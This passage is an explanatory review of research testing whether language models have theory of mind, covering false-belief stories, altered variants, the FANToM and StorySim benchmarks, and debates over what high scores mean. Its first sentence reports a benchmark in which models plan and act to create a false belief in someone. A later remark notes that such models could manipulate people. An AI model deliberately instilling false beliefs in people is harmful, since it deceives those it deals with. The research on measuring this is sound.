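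Frontier models' scores differ much more on tasks that are harder than answering a question about a short story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to create a false belief in someone else, and GPT-5 outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 32 to 46 points.

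## Do high scores survive changes to the story or the question?

In 2023, high scores often didn't survive changes to the story or the question. Models that passed the standard false-belief stories failed when a small change let the character find out the truth. Reasoning models now get most such stories right, but models still do worse than people when they must follow a long conversation or sequence of events. Some of the altered stories are also hard for people or have debatable answers, so failing them is weaker evidence than it first appears.

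### The transparent bag

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) slightly changed stories that GPT-3.5 had passed in Kosinski's study. In one original story, Sam cannot see inside a bag of popcorn and reads its misleading label, "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent. Sam can see the popcorn, so the correct answer is "popcorn", but the model gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

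Ullman also tested the model less directly, by adding that Sam was delighted to have found the bag and having the model complete "She loves eating". The probability of "popcorn" rose from 14% in the original story to 58% with the transparent bag. The model's predictions therefore responded to the transparency, but hardly at all when the sentence was about Sam's belief. Adding an extra space before one of the sentences in the transparent-bag version made "chocolate" more likely than "popcorn" again.

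Ullman tried seven other changes, four of them to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the label or the old location when asked what the character believes.

| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
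| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The wording of the question affected the last result too. When the sentence was about where Mark "will look for" the cat, the probability of "basket" fell from 99% to 54%. This fits the later finding that "thinks" makes models more likely to attribute a false belief. The story is also a little odd, because it says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, although Mark moved the cat himself.

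Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, its average is above 99%, but it evidently hasn't learned a general method of multiplication. This is a good argument as long as the altered story tests the same ability as the original and people who have that ability can solve it, but neither is certain here.

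### More models and more stories

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) applied Ullman's changes to Kosinski's other stories and tested several GPT models. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original unexpected-transfer stories, 83% when someone told the character about the move, and 69% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object lay on them instead of in them. The older GPT-3-davinci-002 scored 67% and 71% on those two changes.

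GPT-4 is unlikely to have lost an ability that the older model had. In all four kinds of altered transfer story, the correct answer is the object's current location, as in a true-belief control, so GPT-4 may just have had a stronger tendency to answer as if the character had a false belief. Like those controls, the altered stories are not a sufficient test by themselves, and a model should get credit only if it solves both the original and altered versions of a story. Shapira and colleagues similarly recommend pairing a hard question with an easy one and requiring both answers to be right.

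The title of their paper refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from its owner. They suggest two reasons why models might respond to similar hints in stories. People rarely write down what is obvious, so a text that mentions a wrong label is usually about someone misled by it. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label the character can't read.

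Shapira and colleagues also tested 15 models on six sets of theory-of-mind questions. The best model got 96% on one set, about the social behaviour of triangles and circles. GPT-4 got 27% on a set of faux pas stories, less than it would have got by always giving the most common answer. They conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard seems too strict, since many people would fail it.

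### What the transparent container tests

In Strachan's study, people also failed two of the three altered versions that the GPT models failed. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) mention in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that people did relatively badly on the transparent container story. If adults with a working theory of mind get this story wrong, a model's error on it can't show that the model lacks one.

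Besides the character's belief, the reader has to infer that a transparent container lets people see in, that someone reading the label also looks at the container, and that someone who looks at ice cream recognises it. Pi and colleagues tested which of these inferences the models were missing by stating them in the text one at a time. They used 14 stories and asked each model about each version 20 times. Guessing between the two foods would give 50%.

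| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

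GPT-4's score rose from 20% to 90% once the text said that the character recognised the contents. The controls in the last two rows show that the improvement does not come just from mentioning a mental state or from adding a sentence, which also puts more text between the label and the question. GPT-4 could therefore work out what the character wanted when the text supplied the missing step. Superficial resemblance to familiar stories is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the versions with higher scores were no closer to the original stories than the versions GPT-4 failed.

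Keller and Eisenmann take this as evidence that many of the errors come from gaps in knowledge of the physical world rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. They argue that a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. But telling the models that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Stating that the character looked did help, and stating that she recognised the contents helped most. The step from seeing something to knowing what it is belongs to theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. The reply that altered stories test skills other than theory of mind is therefore only partly right about this story.

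### Reasoning models on newly written stories

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported how these changes affect reasoning models. They tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude. They ran Claude with reasoning on and off. It was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off completely, so it provides the only direct comparison of results with and without reasoning.

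The five models scored nearly the same on the standard tests. All of them got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne test, and all but Grok did on the second-order one. On Strange Stories they missed only a few items about sarcasm and double bluff, and Claude did equally well with and without reasoning. On the Imposing Memory test, reasoning raised Claude's score from 92% to 100%.

Ullman's stories had been online for years, so the researchers wrote new ones with the same changes. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that contains toys. The table shows the share of available points earned on each story, averaged over two questions. An answer could earn half marks if it was nearly right, or if the model changed it when asked to explain.

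| Change | Claude, reasoning | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Character cannot read | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Friend tells him the truth | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| He wrote the label himself | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Transparent containers, object moved | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
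| Object on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| He hears about the move by phone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| *All seven stories* | 71% | 68% | 64% | 64% | 50% |

The test has only seven stories, so the differences between the reasoning models mean little. Some of the lost points are also due to the questions. In the story about the man who can't read, he looks at a road sign and the model has to predict which way he will turn, but the story doesn't give enough information to tell. R1 sometimes failed to separate the story from the question.

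De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more robust but does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. They say an ordinary model can often reach the right answer but is easily thrown off by an unusual prompt, and reasoning training makes it reach that answer more reliably. They base this partly on earlier research in which reasoning models were more efficient at solving problems that their base models could already solve. Their own scores fit this view. Claude without reasoning never got zero on a question that Claude with reasoning answered correctly. It lost half marks on six questions, and at least once it corrected itself as soon as the researchers asked why.

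In published benchmark results, the reasoning model o1-preview solved 44% of the question sets in FANToM, and GPT-4o solved 11%. FANToM counts a set as solved only if every answer in it is correct, so greater reliability alone could produce a gap like this.

But other results in the same data don't look like greater robustness. On ParaphrasedToMi, a set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, GPT-4o got 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions right, while o1-preview got 100% and 36%, respectively. When o3-mini used high instead of low reasoning effort, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. A more robust model should improve on both kinds of question, or at least not get much worse on either. These models seem to have become more inclined to expect a false belief. However, more reasoning effort raised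 o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49%. As a next step, De Haan and colleagues suggest testing the robustness explanation directly by giving a base model many attempts at each story and checking whether the right answer is among them.

Nearly every model failed on two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view. Claude's reasoning summary contains the phrase "classic false belief task" and the conclusion that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. However, they dropped Ullman's sentence saying that the character looks around the room and kept the one saying that he doesn't know what happened. One could reasonably answer that Adu will look towards the chest first, as he walks in. The zero scores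 may therefore result from matching stories to a familiar plot, a defensible reading of this one, or both.

### Conversations that characters partly miss

Instead of changing the story, a researcher can ask about the same fact in several ways. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANTOM*, built their benchmark around this idea. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and then gets several kinds of question:

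- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.)
- Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? (The model lists the characters, and also answers yes or no for each one.)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (Again as a list and as yes-or-no questions.)

All of the questions depend on who heard Linda. Kim and colleagues say a model has only "illusory" theory of mind if it answers some of them correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. Under their strict score, a set of questions counts as solved only if every answer is right, excluding the one the model gives in its own words. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3% on this measure and people scored 87.5%.

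A rerun in June 2026 used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, chosen to keep the same mix of conversation lengths and question types. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict score at 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. This is a large improvement in three years, though GPT-4 could do better than the 12.3%. One version solved 26.6% of the sets with the short form of the conversations when Kim and colleagues told it to think step by step.

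The human score is uncertain because student volunteers attempted only 32 sets. They got 28 right, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 95%. They also didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for someone who had already listed the characters. Models did have to answer them, which gave them more chances to fail a set. People probably still do better than GPT-5.5, but the real gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

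The models in the rerun did much better on the two-option belief question than on the lists. Part of the difference arises because a list is right only if the model classifies every character correctly. With four characters and a 95% chance of getting each one right, a model would produce a perfect list only 81% of the time. The options also help because "Kailey does not know the breed" raises the possibility that she missed something, whereas a list question leaves the model to check when each person came and went. People's scores were nearly the same in both formats, which suggests that they answered all the questions from the same understanding of who had heard what.

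The errors in the lists have also changed. In 2023, models mostly included people who didn't know the information, while newer models tend to leave out people who do. GPT-5.5 left out one listener who had been present throughout, because he had never said anything to confirm that he had taken in the information. The older kind of error still happens. Opus 4.8 counted a man named Nathaniel as knowing about another speaker's trip to Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation afterwards. Kim and colleagues had already seen signs of this shift when they asked the older models to reason step by step, which made most of them wrongly include fewer people but leave out more.

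Some of the benchmark's official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, which is at least as good an answer because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. An older language model wrote the conversations. Human checkers removed about 9% of the question sets as faulty, but they checked only the answers to the two-option belief questions. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that reads the conversation correctly fails the whole set if one official answer is wrong.

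The change of grader also weakens the comparison with 2023. Kim and colleagues used software that searched the replies for names and keywords and compared numerical representations of their meaning. The rerun used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, which can recognise "everyone except Kailey" as a correct list. A search for names might mark that answer wrong, so some of the improvement may come from more lenient or more accurate grading. Having the new grader mark GPT-4's old answers would show how much. The change of grader is unlikely to account for most of a rise from 12% to 67%, but a difference of a few points between 2023 and 2026 on any one question type would mean little.

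### Stories that a program writes

Ullman warned that publishing a systematic set of altered stories would let developers train models on them, and that a model could then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. One response is to generate new stories for every test. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that tracks what each character knows and searches for plots that a given model gets wrong. GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on one type of story and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0% on another, though these are worst cases because the program selects for difficult plots. Even with this selection, both models reached 75% or more on other types. Both also had trouble tracking plain facts, such as where an object was at some point in the story, so their failures were not only in reasoning about minds.

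The same work supports Ullman's worry. Training a small Llama model on the generated stories raised its score on an older false-belief benchmark by 27 points, but the higher score alone doesn't show whether the model learned to reason about beliefs or became familiar with this kind of plot.

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes StorySim, a program that generates test stories. The researcher specifies the characters, the rooms, the length of the story and a few key events, and StorySim fills in the rest at random without contradicting them. It does not search for difficult plots. Suppose Bob and Alice meet in room 1, and Bob sees Alice leave for room 2. Many events later, while Bob is elsewhere, Alice moves to room 3 and stays there. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is, and the correct answer is room 2. The instructions to the model state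 that a character sees where another goes only when both are in the same place.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 did better when the plot was familiar. Both got 100% on a standard Sally-Anne story with five events, but on random stories of the same length they got 75% and 87%. Changes to the scenario or wording mattered less. GPT-4's accuracy was similar at most settings whether the characters moved between rooms, jumped into holes in a field or joined phone calls, and having another model rewrite the sentences in more natural language usually made little difference.

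Getachew and Saparov also examined whether models fail because they can't follow a long story or can't follow beliefs. They generated stories with 100 events and asked two questions with the same answer. The belief question had the form "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The fact question was where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. A third version replaced the people with objects that someone moves around. They tested GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models on 100 stories each, and every model did worse on the belief question than on the fact question. On the belief question, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4 were only 9 points apart, and the Qwen models' scores were almost identical. Most models did about as well on the fact question with objects as with people.

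This is good evidence that the difficulty goes beyond keeping track of events, but the two questions are not perfectly matched. The fact question specifies which event to look for, the moment when all three were together. To answer the belief question, the model has to work out that this moment is the relevant one and ignore a later one when only Charlie met Alice. Some of the difference in scores may come from this extra search rather than from the mention of beliefs. Answering the fact question correctly is also not strictly necessary for answering the belief question correctly. GPT-5.4 answered the belief question correctly in 10 of the 19 stories where it got the fact question wrong.

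Three-year-olds say where the object really is, but the models showed no clear tendency to make the equivalent error of naming Alice's latest location. GPT-4's most common error was to answer that there was not enough information, even though the instructions said there was, which resembles its caution on the faux pas test. R1's most common error was to run out of space while still working through the events, sometimes after starting again because it judged that the story contained a mistake. The most common wrong location was the room where the characters first met (room 1 in the example). O3-mini did best on first-order questions and worst on second-order ones, where it gave this answer far more often than GPT-4 or R1. Refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how a model represents beliefs than a wrong room is.

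Twelve students who had never seen the task each answered 50 belief questions about the stories and averaged 96% correct. So the difficulty does not come from ambiguity in the stories, though it may in the case of Adu's flower.

None of these results include the newest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 series and Google's Gemini 4. The most recent models tested are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on FANToM, and GPT-5.4 on StorySim. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind*, a survey from June 2026, describes an evaluation of 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, which also found large differences between models and persistent weaknesses.

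## What would make a high score evidence of mentalising?

Suppose a new model gets every false-belief story right, including the altered ones, and matches adults on the rest of the battery. To conclude that it mentalises, one has to assume three things:

- People pass these tests by mentalising.
- The tests offer no easier way to pass.
- The model scores as people do.

Comparing score distributions can support only the last assumption. Finding out how people pass requires studying people, and whether there is an easier way to pass depends on the test and on who or what is taking it.

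### How people pass

Critics of the Sally-Anne test doubt that even people need to mentalise to pass it, since crude rules about seeing and knowing are enough. Adults might also just complete the story with the likeliest next word, although the log odds from the 41 models couldn't account for their answers. In a re-analysis by Trott and colleagues, incidental features, such as which location the text mentions first, explained about 3% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage. Adding GPT-3's log odds raised this to 33%. Instead adding whether the character's belief was true or false raised it to 65.5%, and adding both raised it to 66%.

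Adults evidently don't rely on word patterns alone, but someone using a crude rule about who was out of the room would get the same result.

If a model's log odds fully accounted for people's answers, the result would be hard to interpret. It could mean that people can acquire theory of mind from exposure to language, or that the test measures sensitivity to word patterns in both people and models.

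### Easier ways to pass

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, describes a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would show whether the model relies on this shortcut.

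A high score is evidence against a shortcut only if the shortcut would have produced a lower score. A true-belief control can rule out the shortcut of always naming the old location, but not a better one, such as naming the place where the object was when the character was last in the room. That rule gives the right answer to both the false-belief story and its control, and fails only when the character gets the news some other way, such as by phone. Each added control excludes more rules, and the remaining rules look more and more like keeping track of what the character believes.

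### Scoring as people do

An average score equal to people's shows that a model is "human-level", but not that it is "human-like". Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, call a system human-level if it is as accurate as people, and human-like if it also resembles them in its errors, its uncertainty and the spread of its answers.

A high score on some benchmarks doesn't even show that a model answers as people do, because they compare models with an answer key and not with people. Ying and colleagues had 117 people rate the answer options for 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, two of them about theory of mind. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. They gave one remark an average rating of 69, where 100 meant definitely supportive, but the official answer was "unsupportive". A model with a perfect score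 on such a test would be less like people than one that made some "mistakes". But most of the nine benchmarks cover subjective matters such as humour and morality, so we can't apply the average to simple false-belief stories.

### The same answers from a different computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think researchers disagree about language models largely because they mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Suppose a person sees someone act in a certain way (*A*) and infers a mental state (*M*). A model gets the same information and infers *M*′. One can ask whether the answers match:

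M = M′

Or one can ask whether the person and the model use the same computation to get from the action to the mental state. If the person's computation is *f* and the model's is *f*′, the question is whether:

f = f′

Their analogy is multiplication. A program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, as long as the table contains the problem. If its makers expand the table to include each problem it fails, its score rises, but it still only looks up answers.

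They make a similar point with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether it touches the dot after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but this wouldn't show that children who pass don't recognise themselves either.

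This distinction explains how researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Those who credit GPT-4 with theory of mind mostly point to its human-level answers on standard stories, while those who deny it mostly point to its errors on altered stories, which suggest that it reached the earlier answers in a different way from people. Both can be right, because the first group is asking whether the model gives the same answers as people (*M* = *M*′) and the second whether it reaches them in the same way (*f* = *f*′).

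Hu, Sosa and Ullman want tests to focus on the computation, but psychologists don't agree on what people compute. People may use a theory of how mental states cause actions to reason backwards from actions to mental states, imagine what they would do themselves, or infer a mental state directly from visible cues. If people sometimes do the last, a model that relies on cues might be using a human method.

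We can still learn something about a model's computation from its behaviour. With 20 possible events at each step, there are about ten trillion stories of ten events, far too many to store one by one. A model that did well on a random sample of them would need some general method, though it would remain unclear whether that method involves representing beliefs.

### Kosinski's case for judging by behaviour

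Kosinski considers three explanations of the scores: models recall similar stories, they use superficial patterns, or they track what the characters believe. He accepts that recall and patterns probably account for some of the right answers, and he doesn't claim to have proved that language models have theory of mind. But a model that had memorised similar stories would still have to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and the reversed versions. ChatGPT-4 also mentioned, without being asked, that Sam was surprised to find popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate".

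Kosinski wants critics to be as careful with failures as with successes. A model's failures on a few stories don't show how often it fails, and they may have causes unrelated to mentalising. Kosinski compares this to an intelligence test on which poor children did badly because one item required knowing what a regatta was.

The philosophical argument starts from Alan Turing's observation that we judge whether other people think by how they behave. John Searle's objection is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages. The replies are perfect, but the person doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either.

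Kosinski thinks this applies to single neurons but not to a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. None of the operators understands Chinese, but Kosinski would still credit the whole brain with understanding and theory of mind. A language model is somewhere between a single neuron and this replica, and Kosinski leaves it to the reader to decide whether current models are far enough along that range to have theory of mind.

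The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that a system can't understand anything if its parts only follow instructions. It is weaker support for judging by behaviour, because the replica copies the brain's computation neuron by neuron. That copying guarantees that *f* = *f*′, while a test score shows at most that *M* = *M*′. Ying and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a system could produce human-like outputs without any genuine cognitive processing.

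Kosinski's practical point is stronger. A machine that behaves as if it understood people's beliefs can advise or manipulate them, whatever is happening inside it. But the behaviour has to carry over to new situations, and whether it does depends partly on the computation that produces it.

### Morgan's canon and associative learning

Researchers who study animal behaviour have long faced the same problem, and Pang and colleagues apply that field's methods in the 2025 letter about Kosinski's study. They start from Morgan's canon, the rule that one should explain an animal's behaviour by a lower mental faculty instead of a higher one where possible. They concede that the rule may lack justification but warn against overlooking associative learning. In this kind of learning, which even simple electronic circuits can do, a subject comes to link things that have regularly occurred together.

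Pang and colleagues think developers probably trained or engineered newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, because the models improved so suddenly. But Kosinski's all-or-nothing scoring may make the improvement look more sudden than it was.

They also predict that a model trained on such tasks would infer false beliefs in stories that merely look similar, such as one with a transparent container. Models do make this error, but so do many people, and even base models make a similar one after the word "thinks". The error suggests a model relies on a familiar pattern, but doesn't show that developers trained it on the tests.

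Pang and colleagues point out that the training text, and the feedback used in later training, come from people who have a theory of mind. A model could therefore pass by recognising patterns that people's reasoning has left in the text. Kosinski agrees that exposure to such text is inevitable, and thinks a model might acquire theory of mind this way, much as children seem to learn it from stories and family conversations. The two sides largely agree on where the models' success comes from, but disagree on whether what the models learned amounts to theory of mind.

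The letter suggests two ways to find out. One is to use tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects. The other is to see whether older models improve greatly without any change to the model, for example through better prompts. Such an improvement would suggest that patterns in the training data are enough. The first seems more useful, because an improvement from better prompts could equally mean that the model already had the ability but hadn't been using it.

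Kosinski doesn't appear to have published a reply. He could argue that Morgan's canon is hard to apply to a language model, because thousands of separate associations aren't obviously simpler than one general method of tracking beliefs. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly argue that dismissing models as "just next-token predictors" needs further justification. A model might predict the next token by association, by tracking beliefs or by some mixture of the two.

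Pang and colleagues' main recommendation holds either way. They want several kinds of evidence to point to theory of mind before anyone concludes that language models have it, though they don't rule it out.

### Whether a test for people is valid for models

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the comparison itself. They liken psychological tests to a heart rate monitor, which may display a number when attached to a robot arm even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that because psychologists choose and check test items using answers from a particular group of people, anyone testing another group has to show that the items still measure the same thing.

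Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. In a simple version, a person's score on item *i* is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level of the ability, λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on that ability, αᵢ is a constant that makes an item easier or harder for everyone, and εᵢ is noise. The test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. If α or λ differs between the two groups, a person and a model can get the same score with different levels of ability.

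The faux pas test shows how a score could understate or overstate a model's ability. GPT-4 usually favoured the right answer but didn't give it as a definite answer, which corresponds to a lower α, so its score was too low. A model that always answered "she didn't know" would have a λ of zero and get full marks whatever its ability.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that similar total scores are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a shared trait. In their main example, personality tests, people's average scores are close to the middle of the scale. When half the items are reverse-scored, a model can also score near the middle by giving the same answer to every question. Similar totals are therefore a weak test of whether the model shares the trait, because a good test of a theory should be one that the theory could easily fail.

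Correlations between tests also need careful interpretation. Across the 11 models in Kosinski's study, scores on the unexpected-contents and unexpected-transfer tasks correlated at 0.98. Kosinski takes this as a sign that one ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. But several of the models solved nothing and ChatGPT-4 far outscored the rest, which would produce a high correlation between almost any two tests that only strong models can pass. As Sühr and colleagues say of benchmarks in general, the common factor may be a combination of model size and amount of training data.

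The objection also applies to low scores. If a test isn't valid for models, failing it can't show that they lack theory of mind. Checking invariance would require a representative sample of models, and nobody yet knows how to draw one. Researchers also disagree on whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population.

### A stricter test of GPT-4o

A different approach is to ignore whether a model answers as people do. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, asked whether GPT-4o has a theory in the literal sense, a causal model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. Such a theory could be wrong or quite unlike a human one, but it would have to be:

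- coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs in a systematic way;
- abstract, working the same way in situations that differ only on the surface;
- consistent, so that predicting actions from mental states agrees with inferring mental states from actions.

In the coherence test, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

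The researchers compared the predictions with those of several simple programs. One took account of Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and the others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's predictions matched those of the complete program best. The test was easy, since the complete program chose the nearby box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o's predictions also matched the complete program better than they matched a program that always chose that box, which is some evidence of coherence.

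To test whether GPT-4o was using an abstract theory, the researchers set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket. If GPT-4o applied one theory to both situations, its answers in one should closely predict its answers in the other. The table shows the correlations between the two sets of answers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

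| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected an abstract theory to produce correlations near 1, but choosing fruit and choosing a film aren't quite equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes only action films can't avoid the romance in an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film.

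This small difference matters because the complete program chooses the distant option in only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If a perfectly consistent reasoner also waited for the later film in the two combinations where the early film is mixed and the later one exactly suits the person's taste, its correlation for actions would be 0.78. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is well below that, so its predictions seem to depend on surface details, though less than a comparison with 1 suggests.

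The consistency test uses GPT-4o's predictions of a person's actions to calculate what it should infer about that person's preferences. Suppose Jason believes the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. GPT-4o might give this action a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.4 if he likes both fruits and 0.1 if he likes only oranges. If the three preferences were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only apples is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1), or 64%. A model that uses a single theory for both judgements should give about the same figure when asked directly what Jason likes.

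Because a model might reason in some other way, the researchers also used a more lenient check. They tested whether the mental state GPT-4o had inferred to explain an action would lead it to predict that action. GPT-4o fell short of the maximum on both measures, with both the fruit and the films. The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are "unrelated" is too strong, because an imperfect match doesn't rule out a relation. The study also gives no figures for people, who might not be perfectly consistent either.

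All of these results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024 and tested that November. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues limited their conclusion to GPT-4o in a 2025 abstract, but in the 2026 version, which has the same title, they extended it to language models in general without testing another model. They expect other models to do similarly, because language models have struggled to recover causal models from statistical patterns, but they accept that larger future models might develop a theory of mind. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer words directly, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would do if it worked through the problem first. The study's method is more useful than its findings for assessing current models.

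### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Comparing individual errors would show more than comparing total scores. If a model and a typical person each get 80 out of 100 items right, they should share about four errors by chance (20% of 20). If they reach their answers the same way, they should share many more, and the model should be least certain where people disagree most. Some shared errors may come from confusing items, which could cause errors whatever the method. Few shared errors would be evidence against a human-like computation, but not against Kosinski's view, since a model could track beliefs in its own way or make fewer mistakes than people.

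Evidence from inside the model bears more directly on how it produces its answers. If a model represents Sally's belief separately from the marble's location, changing that representation should change its answers about where she will look, what she will say and whether she will be surprised. If it relies on a separate association for each answer, a change that affects one may leave the others unchanged. Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn that researchers still need a definition of theory of mind to know what to look for. Psychological models suggest possible things to look for, such as separate variables for beliefs, desires and goals.

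Researchers can also check whether a model takes other people's beliefs into account when it acts. A model helping Sally find her marble should tell her that it has been moved if she didn't see this happen, but needn't mention it if she did. A general method of tracking beliefs should work here, while an association learned from test questions might not. A model could still fail because it plans badly, so the test would need a matching task that requires the same planning but doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

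## Why do different models get similar scores?

Two models may get almost the same score because they share training data or an ability, but in many theory-of-mind studies the test was too short or too easy to tell them apart. Even models with equal scores may be getting different items right.

### How close the scores really are

In StorySim, Getachew and Saparov gave every model 100 stories. On the second-order belief questions, the Qwen 3.5 models scored almost the same, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were only 9 points apart. If two models each get about half the stories right, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points. The 9-point gap could therefore be luck. Near-identical scores could also be luck, since two models with true accuracies of 50% and 55% would score within two points of each other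 about one time in five.

All the models read the same 100 stories, but these figures treat each model as if it had read a different set. A paired comparison, which uses only the stories that one model solved and the other didn't, would be more precise. If the better GPT model solved 11 stories that the other missed, and missed 2 that the other solved, the 9-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the numbers were 29 and 20, the gap would still be 9 points but the margin would be about 14. Getachew and Saparov have published the models' answers, so readers can count these stories themselves.

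Models from different makers scored alike in some StorySim experiments but not in others. In one, the researchers varied the number of events between when Bob last sees Alice leave a room and when she moves again without his knowledge. GPT-4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of Qwen had almost identical scores when there were few events in between, but their scores spread out when there were more. In the comparison on 100 stories, DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse than all the GPT and Qwen models.

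In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also tied on ToMi, a set of Sally-Anne-style stories, but not on SocialIQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Both got 70% on ToMi, and both got 73% when Shapira and colleagues asked them to reason step by step. On SocialIQa, GPT-3.5 got 67% and GPT-4 got 79%.

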